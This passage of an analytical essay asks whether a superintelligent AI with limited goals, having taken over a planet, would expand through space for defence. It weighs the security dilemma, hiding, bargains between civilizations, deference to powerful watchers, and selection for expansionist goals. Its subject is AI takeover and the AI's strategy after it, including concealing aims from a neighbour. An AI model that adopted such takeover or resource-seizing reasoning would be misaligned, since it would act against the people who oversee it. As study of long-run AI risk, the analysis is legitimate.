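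Expansion may also raise *q*. In the earlier example of a sparsely populated universe, an AI had a 10 per cent chance of contact if it stayed at home and a 55 per cent chance if it spread. The additional rivals couldn't send craft to its home at the same speed, but faster craft or hostile signals might get through. If these rivals are as dangerous as the others, the AI's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 if it stays at home and 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 if it expands. Expansion would then be a mistake even if *c* and *r* were both zero.

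A good reason to take some territory also does not justify taking everything within reach. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the number of stars the AI holds halves its chance of losing to an invader, starting from 0.4 with one star. By the time it holds a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the chance is about 0.0002. Expanding to ten galaxies would halve it again, but with *q* at 1 per cent this lowers the AI's overall risk of losing by only about one in a million. Expanding is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less risk than it removes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI would prefer to spend all the universe's resources on defence. This follows only if each further step is almost perfectly safe, or if the protection from additional territory falls off much more slowly than in this example.

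### Waiting until a rival appears

A satisfied AI could avoid many of these risks by staying at home, keeping watch with good telescopes, and expanding only if it saw a rival coming. Whether this would work depends mostly on the rival's speed.

Suppose the rival starts *D* light years away and expands at speed *v*, a fraction of the speed of light. If we ignore the growth of space, the first light from its expansion takes *D* years to arrive and its front takes *D*/*v* years. The AI therefore has

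D × (1/v − 1)

years of warning. If it launches its own probes as soon as it sees the light, and they travel as fast as the rival's, the two fronts meet at a distance of D × (1 − v)/2 from the AI's home. The table gives the results for a rival that starts a billion light years away.

| Rival's speed as a fraction of light speed | Warning time | Distance from home where the fronts meet |
|---|---|---|
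| 0.5 | 1 billion years | 250 million light years |
| 0.9 | 111 million years | 50 million light years |
| 0.99 | 10 million years | 5 million light years |
| 0.999 | 1 million years | 500,000 light years |

If the AI had started expanding at the same time as the rival, the fronts would have met 500 million light years from home at any of these speeds. Waiting halves the distance the AI can cover if the rival expands at half the speed of light. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, waiting cuts the distance to a hundredth and the volume to roughly a millionth. This is the main argument against waiting, and it is strongest at the speeds that best explain why astronomers see no aliens.

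Yet even a front 5 million light years away would leave a waiting AI time to settle both the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, which is about half that distance from us. Those two galaxies might be enough to defend itself if holding a galaxy takes far fewer resources than capturing one, but the AI would probably lose if the outcome depends on which side has more stars.

Waiting also works only if the AI can see its rival coming, and a civilization that left its territory looking natural would give no warning. A few distant outposts would help. If a front moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light reached an outpost 100 million light years from home, the outpost could send an alarm that arrived about a million years before the front. The AI would have to expand a little to set up these outposts, but it could leave almost everything between them empty.

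*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), an article on international relations, describes a similar difference between Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions and still have time to stop it. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it tried to control events in neighbouring states much earlier. An AI facing slow rivals is in Britain's position, and one facing rivals that travel at nearly the speed of light is closer to Austria's. An AI with strong enough defences could wait safely even with little warning, because it would survive misjudging a rival.

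### The security dilemma

Jervis explains how states that want nothing from one another can still end up competing. No higher authority can enforce agreements between them, so each has to protect itself. Many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe, which scholars call the security dilemma. For example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also threaten any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

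States provide the closest human precedent for defensive expansion. Jervis points out that even a state content with the status quo may seize land outside its borders to secure supplies or keep enemies at a distance. The new land then needs protection too. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found "a new sphere which we have got to guard" to protect the approaches to India, and that these approaches kept moving further from India. An AI that wanted a buffer around one star could face the same problem if it also felt obliged to defend the buffer.

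A 1903 British army memorandum, quoted by Jervis, shows how defensive reasoning can mislead. It considered building a railway to Seistan, a region near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum favoured building, but Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. The case for defensive expansion has the same gap if it considers only expanding or being overrun, and leaves out the chance that the neighbours are also satisfied.

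Two satisfied AIs would each do best if both stayed at home. Jervis describes this kind of situation with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters cooperate, they trap the stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers to cooperate, so only the fear that another won't can stop them. For AIs, distance makes this fear hard to remove. An AI that could study a neighbour a billion light years away would see it as it was a billion years ago. Jervis stresses that states cannot bind their successors, and a peaceful civilization might likewise have changed its aims since the light left it.

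The dilemma could therefore increase the number of rivals. If satisfied AIs tend to expand out of fear, each of them faces other frightened AIs as well as civilizations that want territory for its own sake, which raises *q* for all of them. Jervis also observes that the dilemma is weaker when a state has pressing uses at home for the money it would spend on arms. A satisfied AI has few such uses, meaning that *c* is small. Being satisfied makes it unlikely to attack anyone for gain, but also removes a common reason for limiting its defences.

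States differ in important ways from civilizations in separate galaxies. States deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a reason to keep agreements and a chance to learn whom they can trust. They also know that their neighbours exist, whereas an AI might spread through a million galaxies to guard against civilizations that don't exist. And a state that arms itself usually alarms its neighbours quickly. An AI expanding at nearly the speed of light would alarm its neighbours only shortly before it arrived, for the same reason that it would get little warning of them. The AI would thus have less reason to hold back for fear of provoking an early response.

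### Whether the argument proves too much

A natural objection is that the same reasoning would justify preparing against almost anything, since nobody can show that an imaginable threat has exactly zero chance of occurring. If a minute chance of aliens in 500 million years justifies occupying galaxies, then people today should apparently give up much of what they value to prepare for the same aliens. Some remote threats also call for opposite precautions, since aliens might attack civilizations that stay small or only those that expand.

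Naudé accepts something like this conclusion for humanity. Partly because of possible alien threats, he recommends developing AI faster as a precaution and maintaining economic growth until people can build artificial general intelligence and expand into the galaxy. Most people would balk at this, which seems reasonable, because money spent on defence against distant aliens cannot be spent on health, housing or more immediate dangers.

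A satisfied AI would not face this trade-off, so the argument could be sound for the AI without being sound for people. The argument also does not imply that any threat, however unlikely, justifies any response. The inequality already accounts for the risk that territory would attract attackers, because this would raise Lₓ. If Lₓ became larger than L₀, no value of *q* would make expansion worthwhile.

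A stricter rule would prove too much. Lane supports the idea that a civilization would act decisively against possible dangers by citing a 2001 remark by Dick Cheney, then the American vice president. Cheney argued that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to obtain a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. In the example where *q* is 1 per cent and *r* is 0.01, treating the threat as certain raises the gain from 0.003 to 0.3, so the AI expands at a risk more than three times as large as the benefit it can actually expect. Turchin and Denkenberger give historical examples of the same danger. They argue that turning a good cause into a military one often does more harm than good, and describe how the Cold War consumed a large part of the Soviet Union's resources.

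The reply to the objection is strongest when the threat is fairly likely. As *q* falls, protection becomes less valuable, but sending out self-replicating probes remains just as dangerous. If the chance of a hostile arrival were one in a billion and territory still lowered the chance of losing by 0.3, expansion would be worthwhile only if its own risk were below three in ten billion. A probe programme with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a hostile branch would carry more than three thousand times that risk.

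## The view that a satisfied AI would stay small, hide or share space

Expansion could destroy what a satisfied AI wants to protect, so the AI has reason to look for other ways to stay safe. It could fortify a small territory, hide, reach agreements with its neighbours, or defer to more powerful civilizations. The best choice depends largely on what the aliens are like.

### A small territory with distant sensors

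In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) contrasts two kinds of advanced civilization. An "empire-state" spreads among the stars and uses resources across a huge volume. A "city-state" stays around its home star, perhaps brings in material from a few nearby systems, and focuses on using what it has more efficiently. Ćirković thinks expansion beyond a certain size makes a civilization less efficient, partly because signals take longer to cross it.

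A city-state would have enough energy for a very long time, so a satisfied AI would not have to move when the Sun died. Fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković notes that the gravitational field of the dead star left behind offers at least ten times as much. For example, a machine that extracted 5 per cent of the Sun's mass as energy could supply power at the Sun's present output for about 740 billion years, more than fifty times the present age of the universe.

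Ćirković expects city-states to watch the galaxy closely with telescopes and tiny probes, much as ancient Greek cities kept scouts and agents far beyond their own land. Naudé also mentions the possibility that advanced AI systems might explore by remote sensing and never need to visit other planetary systems. A satisfied AI could use such sensors to watch distant regions while staying at home.

But sensors also give attackers a way in. Naudé describes how a hostile alien AI might broadcast a computer program that takes over any civilization that downloads and runs it. An AI that listened to the whole sky would have to treat every signal as a possible attack.

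Ćirković's case also leaves out the most relevant danger, conquest by another civilization. He defines advanced civilizations as already immune to almost everything that could end them, short of an event that destroyed the universe. That leaves mainly internal dangers such as tyranny, which he thinks empires are more exposed to because rulers can turn large military forces on their own citizens. But a satisfied AI cannot assume that it is immune to conquest. Ćirković's main reason for doubting that machine civilizations would expand is that they might lose the biological urge to breed and fill every niche, but an AI without that urge could still fear losing what it has.

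His more useful point is that conquering occupied systems uses far more resources than settling empty ones, so an expanding civilization has reason to take the empty ones first. In a later review, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Ćirković also describes a proposal by Haqq-Misra and Baum that large-scale expansion may be unsustainable, leaving compact civilizations that grow slowly if at all. An AI surrounded by such civilizations would face little threat from them.

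A simulation gives some evidence that small civilizations can survive beside large ones. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) follows several civilizations that settle planets and compete for them. Even the largest civilizations left wide gaps between their colonies, where small ones unexpectedly survived. History offers weaker support. Ćirković notes that city-states have been far more common than empires, but he calls this kind of argument his weakest, and the Greek cities he takes as a model eventually lost their independence to Macedon, a larger kingdom.

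### Hiding

The dark forest hypothesis is named after a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, which compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters who move as quietly as possible and shoot any other hunter they find. Naudé explains that the hypothesis rests on two premises. The first is that civilizations cannot be sure of one another's intentions, because they are too far apart to communicate well and must ultimately compete for finite resources. The second is that a weak civilization may suddenly make enormous technological progress and become dangerous. It therefore seems safest to destroy any civilization one finds and to avoid being noticed.

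Naudé argues that any advanced aliens people meet will probably be AI systems, and uses two simple games to show why they might attack. In the first, Earth decides whether to broadcast a signal. A civilization at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, then strikes, replies or stays silent. A strike destroys Earth and benefits the attacker by removing a possible future enemy. Any other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The neighbour would therefore strike if it heard a signal, so Earth does best to stay silent. In the second game, the neighbour already knows about Earth and moves first. It strikes because Earth might attack if given the chance.

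These results follow from the payoffs in both games, where a strike always succeeds, uses up nothing of value and never exposes the attacker, and peaceful contact has no value. Suppose instead that the neighbour sees a 1 per cent chance that Earth will one day destroy it, and a 2 per cent chance that striking will lead to its own destruction because part of Earth's civilization survives or somebody else sees the attack. It would then do better to hold back. Naudé mentions that an attacker would have to worry about revealing its location, but the games don't include this risk.

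Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, draws on the history of nuclear deterrence and concludes that rational civilizations should avoid unprovoked attacks because they could hardly be sure of success. He expects wars between civilizations to be rare. He also considers sending messages fairly safe, since a nervous recipient would have to wonder whether the message was bait to expose hostile civilizations.

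The computer scientist Harvey Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, studies how the possibility of unknown onlookers changes the decision to attack. Of the sixteen earlier treatments he examined, ten assume that all the players are known. In his model, an agent has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants to survive for as many rounds as possible. Suppose one course gives it *m* more expected rounds than another if no unknown agent interferes. Let *a* be its chance of getting through a round in which nobody attacks, and *n* the number of rounds after the first. The better course stays better, whatever else the agent believes, as long as the chance that an unknown agent interferes is no more than

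m / (m + a(n − 1))

If a neighbour is certain to attack in every round after the first and *a* is 0.9, Dam calculates that over two such rounds an agent that strikes can expect to last 2.63 rounds, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is therefore sure to remain the better choice only if the chance of interference is at most 44.5 per cent. This threshold falls to 39.8 per cent over six rounds and 3.9 per cent over two hundred. The fall matters for a satisfied AI, which may want to protect its home for billions of years.

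Dam's result shows that, above the threshold, some beliefs about the unknown agents would favour doing something other than striking, but striking is not necessarily wrong. The threshold is higher if unknown agents are too far away to respond quickly. In the six-round case, it rises to 76.8 per cent if no response can arrive before the fifth round. The result therefore counts most strongly against a first strike when unknown civilizations might be close by.

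Being noticed can even help an agent survive. In one of Dam's examples, a strong attacker can attack only once. Attacking the agent is worth 0.891 to the attacker and attacking elsewhere is worth 0.847, so it attacks the agent. But if the agent has revealed itself to a weaker enemy, that enemy attacks first and has a one in ten chance of destroying the agent. Because the agent may already be gone, attacking it is now worth only 0.803 to the strong attacker, which attacks elsewhere instead. The agent's expected survival rises from 1.97 to 4.87 of seven rounds.

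Hiding would be easier for a satisfied AI than for most civilizations, because it could make do with little energy. Ćirković notes that efficient civilizations would be hard to see in any case, since light that escapes into space is wasted energy. But every machine gives off some heat, and Dam assumes that any civilization is detectable in principle. Earth is also a poor place to hide, because its atmosphere has shown chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, and light carrying those signs has already left. An AI could move to a remote star near the edge of the galaxy, unless its goal was tied to Earth or the Sun.

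The same fear could push an AI in the opposite direction. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers civilizations that travel at nearly the speed of light. They age so slowly that, by their own clocks, rivals elsewhere could soon become dangerous. Such a civilization might hide, or it might send out probes to destroy possible enemies in advance (the Berserker hypothesis). A satisfied AI that chose the probes would have to send weapons wherever a rival might arise.

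Hiding works best against enemies that attack only what they detect, and offers much less protection against an expanding civilization that settles every star, because its settlers would reach the AI even if they weren't looking for it.

### Living alongside other civilizations

Civilizations that keep spreading eventually meet others, which they can try to drive out or share space with. Because sharing can benefit both sides, the civilizations that spread furthest may be those willing to share, at least with neighbours that do the same. Suppose 100 civilizations expand through the same region. If each keeps the others out, the average civilization ends up with one hundredth of the region, even if nobody fights, but if they all share, each can have a presence throughout it.

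A civilization that hoped to share space would have several reasons to leave its territory looking natural. Galaxies it had stripped of resources would offer little to a newcomer. Visible engineering could also attract more advanced civilizations looking for resources, make its builders seem to want everything for themselves, and give hostile civilizations time to prepare.

A satisfied AI does not want expansion for its own sake, but it still has reasons not to look greedy. It can also share more easily because it wants so little. It would be hard to tell which neighbours would share in return, because a civilization that planned to take everything could behave peacefully until it was strong enough to do so.

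### Bargains between civilizations

An agent with limited wants can be satisfied in a bargain with a small share of resources. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that human values are limited in this way, since people would much prefer the certain use of one galaxy to a 1 per cent chance of using a hundred.

Suppose a satisfied AI and an expanding neighbour both claim the same 1,000 galaxies. One galaxy would give the AI 98 per cent of the satisfaction it could ever get, while the neighbour values galaxies in strict proportion to their number. They can fight, with the winner taking everything, or agree that the AI keeps one galaxy and the neighbour takes 999. The AI prefers the agreement unless its chance of winning is above 98 per cent, and the neighbour prefers it unless that chance is below 0.1 per cent. Between those figures, both gain from the agreement. If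 war would destroy some galaxies, the neighbour might accept even when the AI had almost no chance of winning.

Making the agreement last is harder. Once the neighbour has settled its 999 galaxies, the AI's chance of winning a war may fall below 0.1 per cent, and the neighbour would then gain by breaking its promise. If the neighbour's home were 100 million light years away, the AI would wait 200 million years for a reply to a complaint. Neither side could see much of what the other was building deep inside its own territory, so they might have to limit agreements to things both could check at the border.

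Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. That third AI could guard the border and respond to violations without waiting for orders. But an AI that let others inspect its mind might reveal weaknesses, and a more advanced neighbour might show a harmless mind while hiding its real aims. Inspecting the neighbour's representatives at the border would also not show whether the neighbour had changed at home since they left.

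An agreement to share space needs less trust if breaking it would bring no gain. The AI could remove the gain by threatening to make its galaxy useless to a conqueror, for example by using up or scattering the galaxy's fuel. The threat would be believable, because an AI about to lose everything it valued would lose nothing more by carrying it out. But nobody knows whether an AI could ruin a galaxy faster than an invader could take it.

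### Watchers who are already here

Powerful neighbours may be much closer than the grabby aliens model suggests. If quiet expansionist aliens exist, people may always have lived in their territory. Such aliens would spread widely but leave their territory looking natural. They would let life and intelligence arise there, and step in only to stop young civilizations from becoming rivals. They might do this to avoid attracting enemies, to learn from younger civilizations, or to prevent conflict among their own scattered settlements by keeping their presence thin.

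The self-indication assumption favours this idea, because quiet aliens leave room for more observers like us than grabby ones do. But it favours any crowded universe in the same way, so the support is weak. Quiet aliens also do not explain why humanity appeared so early, unless they stop new life from arising once they meet other expanding civilizations.

Such watchers would have good reason to keep an AI built on Earth from taking over the galaxy, so the possibility that they exist could deter it from spreading quickly. In the inequality for defensive expansion, this possibility raises *r*, the risk that expanding destroys what the AI values. In the earlier example, where territory was worth 0.003 of the value of the AI's goal, the AI should stay at home if there is more than a 0.3 per cent chance that watchers would destroy it for expanding but leave it alone if it stayed. Watchers who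 stopped other expanding civilizations would also make a hostile arrival less likely, which lowers *q*.

A successful takeover would be evidence against the existence of watchers, because they might have been expected to intervene. Suppose the AI initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that watchers exist, and an 80 per cent chance that they would stop a takeover if they did. After taking over undisturbed, it should put the chance that they exist at about 2 per cent. That would still be enough to deter it from expanding if it thought such watchers had at least a one in six chance of destroying an AI that expanded.

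But this would most easily deter the AIs with the least desire to spread. An AI that valued galaxies in proportion to their number and hoped to gain a billion would hardly be put off by a 2 per cent risk of destruction.

It is also unclear why a civilization able to use whole galaxies would leave them alone, or how it could make every faction follow the same policy. Defenders of the idea reply that a large majority could restrain a few rebels, and that the earliest civilization in a region could impose its policy on later ones. But the idea is very hard to test, because a galaxy ruled by undetectable aliens looks the same from Earth as an empty one.

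### The cosmic host

Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host could include galaxy-sized civilizations, superintelligent AIs, gods or, if we live in a simulation, its operators. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists and may support norms, somewhat as countries support the Geneva Conventions. Newcomers would then have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms. In return, the norms might let them use some of the resources they control however they like.

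An AI with satiable goals would fit in well with the "cosmic host", Bostrom's term for the powerful civilizations or other agents that may already exist. He suggests that the host may care most about how cooperative a new AI is, which may depend partly on how easily limited resources satisfy it. He adds that building a superintelligence with highly satiable goals might be technically easier than aligning one fully with what people want.

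The host might also influence regions it cannot reach. If an AI cares about what happens in places the host controls, the host could base its actions there on how it predicts the AI will behave at home. For example, if an AI wanted to minimize suffering throughout the universe, the host could reward it for cooperating by preventing suffering in places the AI could never visit. An AI that cared only about its own star system would have no such incentive. It would have a selfish reason to obey only if it might one day meet the host or if it lived in a simulation run by the host.

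The case for deferring to a host relies on a series of assumptions:

- Advanced civilizations are rational in some shared sense.
- At least some of them can coordinate across enormous distances.
- They have stable preferences about the universe as a whole.
- Some of those preferences give others a reason to comply.
- A superintelligent AI could find out what those preferences are.

All of these are open to doubt. Octopuses behave intelligently without building anything like human technology, so alien minds may not reason about cooperation as people do. Civilizations separated by millions of light years may be unable to negotiate. Some might lie dormant for billions of years until the universe cools and computing becomes more efficient, then wake up with different views from the rest of the host. An AI may be unable to tell by reasoning alone whether a host exists, so it might have to look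 for aliens first.

Norms are different from domination. People follow a norm partly because they expect others to follow it too. If a rule exists only because a much stronger civilization can impose it while giving up almost nothing, a weaker AI has a reason to obey, but not necessarily a moral one. A satisfied AI may not care about the difference. If it has reason to think that someone powerful punishes rapid expansion, it can decide against expanding rapidly without relying on most of the assumptions above.

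A satisfied AI would still have to guess what the powerful want. Bostrom describes a case in which most of them are misaligned AIs that happen to share one goal. They might then prefer a newcomer with the same goal, even if it would use resources without limit.

### One insatiable neighbour

If a civilization within reach has an insatiable goal and expands as fast as it can, hiding would probably only delay a satisfied AI's loss of its star system. Every star system is worth something to such a neighbour, so it has reason to fill even the gaps where a small civilization might hide. A delay could be enough for an AI whose goal had a time limit, but not for one that wanted to keep its star system as long as possible.

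Leaving space open for others would fail sooner, because the neighbour would take whatever the AI left. But a bargain could survive. The neighbour in the example above would accept 999 galaxies out of 1,000 if fighting for the last one put more than one galaxy at risk. A small fortified territory could survive for the same reason, even without an agreement. In both cases, the AI has to ensure that an attacker would lose more than it gained by taking the AI's territory. Whether it can do so depends on how many resources it takes to hold territory compared with capturing it. Neither approach would work against a neighbour that wanted to destroy every other civilization regardless of its own losses.

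Deference would help only if somebody stronger was willing to stop the neighbour. Ćirković mentions a suggestion by Parkinson that efficient city-states might contain would-be empires. But each city-state would prefer the others to do the work, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In the standard version, each of *N* players decides alone whether to act. Acting costs *c*, and everyone loses *L* if nobody acts. If all the players reason in the same way, the chance that nobody acts is

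(c/L)^(N/(N − 1))

If *c* is a tenth of *L*, for example, this chance is 1 per cent with two players and about 8 per cent with ten. The chance would be lower for satisfied AIs if they had little use for the resources spent on fighting. They would still risk losing control of the large forces they built. Any AI that took part would also have to send those forces far beyond its home, so it would end up expanding for defence.

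## The view that competition rewards expansionist goals

A satisfied AI that stays small leaves nearly all of space to whoever wants it. Some argue that competition favours agents that want expansion for its own sake. They borrow from evolutionary biology, where lineages that leave more descendants in more places come to outnumber the rest.

### Colonists at the leading edge

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) presents an economic model of colonists spreading outwards from one starting point. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Dust and breakdowns destroy some seeds on the way. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land at an empty oasis keeps it, because he doubts that anyone could enforce property rights over empty stars against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

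What counts in this race is a lineage's average speed, including its stops. If each journey covers a distance *x* at speed *v*, and colonists spend a time *s* at each oasis before launching, the average speed is

x / (s + x/v)

Suppose each journey covers 100 light years at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Colonists who stop for 10 years between journeys average about 83 per cent of the speed of light. Those who stop for 50 years, perhaps to build something they value, average about 62 per cent. After a billion years, ignoring the expansion of space, the slower colonists are about 200 million light years behind.

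Hanson's main argument is that competition at the front uses up any surplus. Suppose each colony there can land two successful seeds. Its members could instead leave a little earlier, with fewer resources, and land only one. Their numbers would stop growing, but they would pull ahead of the others and become the new front. Their descendants could then do the same, for as long as any surplus remains. The process stops only when a colony at the front lands, on average, one successful seed out of all those it launches. By then, a lineage that spends anything on other purposes drops behind.

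The same pressure affects the design of the craft. If the risk of destruction per light year is constant, doubling a seed's toughness cuts the number of launches needed for one to survive to its square root. Where a trillion plain seeds would be needed, a million that are twice as tough would be enough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

Hanson concludes that colonists at the front, once it is far from the starting point, would "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". He compares the front to a wildfire that races through the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

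### Conditions for the race

The model assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that the colonization front travels a long way before it meets another. Hanson describes these assumptions as commonly considered, not as the only reasonable ones. An AI that has just taken over a planet may not meet the first two, since one agent with one set of goals controls everything. Whether it would stay unified as it expanded is disputed.

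Hanson (2008) writes that some of our descendants might strip their surroundings as fast as possible, while others might disturb them as little as possible. He expects the mix to depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In biology, coordination is only local. Genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but bodies and tribes compete.

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom raised a related worry that unguided evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organization while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. He argued that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to control evolution. A single AI governing a planet could adopt such a policy without having to persuade anyone, so its planet would start out better protected against this process than a planet of competing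 states.

Hanson's model also leaves out aliens, though he notes that a colonization wave might run into another coming the other way. Meeting a neighbour would end the race for empty stars along the shared border, so close neighbours would give selection less time to work. The later grabby aliens model predicts a long enough wait before such meetings to leave plenty of time for selection if colonists make short journeys.

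### What the fastest leave behind

Hanson's colonists do not end up owning most of the resources in the space they cross, which complicates the claim that competition gives expansionists control of the universe. They want whatever supports fast growth, and large projects, such as collecting most of a star's light, may take too long to be useful to them. Colonists who fall behind and keep their ancestors' values hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations. Hanson originally offered the model to explain why the sky looks so empty. A wave of colonists might have passed long ago and left behind vast unused resources and a few untouched stars like the Sun.

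A slower lineage could then use the resources that the first wave leaves behind. Hanson points out that a second wave moving at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach less than half the volume, because 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. But half of a very large region may be more than a satiable lineage needs. He says slower waves with different values may be the most serious omission from his analysis.

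The model predicts which goals colonists at the front will have. It does not show that those goals will govern most matter, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from it. That would also require expansionist lineages to settle the places they pass and keep them, as the later grabby aliens model assumes expanding civilizations do.

### Selection between civilizations and within them

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) generalizes Hanson's idea. Buhler argues that some values lead to more expansion than others, so, all else equal, we should expect the more expansionist values to be more common among the civilizations that hold the most territory. This selection can happen between civilizations, when those with more expansionist values get more territory, and within a civilization, when the members or lineages with more expansionist values end up controlling more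 of its resources.

If a civilization locks in its values early, only selection between civilizations remains. Otherwise, Buhler thinks selection within civilizations matters far more, because there is much more room for it. He expects advanced AI to make selection within civilizations faster and stronger. He cites Hanson's suggestion that people today live in an unusual "Dream Time" in which they are free to value almost anything. Agents in a civilization devoted to colonizing space would probably lose that freedom.

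A small difference in speed shows why the two processes differ so much in strength. Suppose two lineages leave the same planet together, one at 90 per cent of the speed of light and the other at 91 per cent. After a billion years, ignoring the expansion of space, the faster lineage is 10 million light years ahead, four times the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. By then it reaches each new galaxy about 11 million years before the slower one, which is enough time to settle the whole galaxy.

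If two separate civilizations expand at these speeds, starting at the same moment a billion light years apart, their fronts meet about 497 million light years from the slower one's home, instead of the 500 million they would at equal speeds. The slower civilization loses only a small part of its territory. A 1 per cent advantage is therefore decisive on a shared front but hardly matters between civilizations that start far apart.

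### A mixed population of victorious AIs

Suppose AIs have taken over 100 planets, one on each. Ten of the AIs have expansionist goals and spread at 91 per cent of the speed of light. The other 90 are satiable, and some of them expand for defence at 90 per cent. If all the expanding AIs start at the same time and have not yet met, each one's territory is proportional to the cube of its speed, so an expansionist AI holds about 3 per cent more than a defensive one. AIs that stay at home hold almost nothing. The share held by AIs with expansionist goals therefore depends on how many satiable AIs expand.

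| Satiable AIs that expand for defence | Share of territory held by expansionist AIs |
|---|---|
| All 90 | 10 per cent |
| 45 | 19 per cent |
| 10 | 51 per cent |
| 1 | 91 per cent |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Selection between civilizations depends mainly on whether a civilization expands, and very little on how much it wants to. If fear of aliens makes most satiable AIs expand, the behaviour claim is true and this part of the goals claim is weak. If most of them don't expand, expansionist goals dominate, as in the earlier example of ten civilizations.

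The outcome is very different if the same mixture of goals exists within a single expanding civilization. Suppose 99 per cent of its colonists are satiable and spread at 90 per cent of the speed of light, while 1 per cent are expansionist and spread at 91 per cent. After 250 million years the expansionists are 2.5 million light years ahead. Even if the satiable colonists hold nearly everything settled by then, that region is only a sixty-fourth of the volume inside the expansionists' front after a billion years, so the satiable colonists would then hold less than 2 per cent of the territory.

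This result assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first can settle and hold it, and that the majority never speeds up in response. A satiable colonist might not mind the loss, because it did not want those galaxies for their own sake. But it would have expansionist neighbours on every side, much closer than any alien civilization was when the expansion began.

### Goals that require caution

Values can also slow an expansion without opposing it. Buhler argues that the most powerful civilizations will probably care little about suffering. Suppose two groups compete to colonize the same region and both want to fill it with happy lives, but one also wants to avoid causing suffering. Expansion would bring that group both happy lives and some suffering, so it has a reason to go carefully, while the other group can leave at once.

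The careful group can't expand first and leave all its precautions against suffering until later. It needs to plan how to avoid terrible wars before it meets anyone to fight, and if the machines that run the expansion might suffer, it has to deal with that before building them. It also has more to lose if somebody corrupts its values on the way, so it would put more resources into protecting them. It might try joining the faster group and pushing for restraint, but this would slow the faster group down, and the more outspoken advocates of restraint would probably lose influence.

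A satiable AI that expands to protect its home faces a similar problem. The risk *r*, that expansion destroys what the AI values, gives it a reason to test its probes thoroughly, limit what they can do and send fewer of them. It can't put off these precautions, because probes that turned hostile would be hard to recall. An AI that only wanted to spread would mind much less if its descendants fought one another or changed their other aims, provided they kept spreading. So even with the same technology, a satiable AI may travel more slowly than an expansionist one because of its goal.

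The size of the slowdown is unclear. A one-time delay of 10,000 years for testing before departure would make almost no difference over a billion years, but an extra check at every stop could be decisive if the stops were frequent.

A civilization can also lose the competition because it refuses to do something. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* imagines that the most advanced technology requires covering half of one's planets with computer chips. A civilization that hated the idea would refuse, and rivals willing to do it would overwhelm it. If there were many ways to get the same technology, the civilization could choose another. The strength of selection against a value therefore depends partly on how many ways there are to become powerful.

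### Patience

In Hanson's model, selection favours long time horizons as well as fast expansion. Once the front has settled into a steady pattern, a seed that lands at a given position relative to the front is worth the same whenever it lands. Hanson infers that colonists have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the front. He also finds that the favoured colonists would not leave their home system in earnest until growth there began to slow. The most competitive lineage might spend a long time building up resources before it launched anything.

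A satiable AI that wants to keep its home for as long as possible can be just as patient as an expansionist one. Competition can favour an agent because it wants to spread, or because it plans far enough ahead to see that spreading serves its other goals. Either trait can partly replace the other, so selection would eliminate impatient AIs with modest goals much more reliably than patient ones.

The two kinds of patience still differ. Hanson's colonists care about returns that keep pace with the front and discount those that fall behind it, whereas an AI protecting its home cares about returns at home, however far the front has moved. If it had to choose between making its home system safer and keeping the lead, the AI would choose safety and fall behind. It could match an expansionist for as long as defence required more territory, but that might be only a few galaxies.

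### Filters before the first launch

Selection may act on a civilization before it reaches space. Life has to arise on a suitable planet, one species has to become dominant, and particular countries and companies have to get ahead of the others. Then a few people gain influence over the first very powerful AI systems. At each stage the early and fast competitors tend to win, and some of these races may leave only one winner. Nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate damage would eliminate some civilizations, more often those that cooperate badly or spend a long time with the means to destroy themselves.

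On this account, the agents that shape space-faring civilizations, especially the largest ones, are probably more alike than the range of conceivable alien minds suggests. The case is speculative, because nobody has measured how much each filter narrows that range. Some filters may also favour restraint. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that aggressive civilizations would not long survive the invention of apocalyptic weapons, so the societies that lasted long enough to settle the galaxy would be those least inclined to conquer it.

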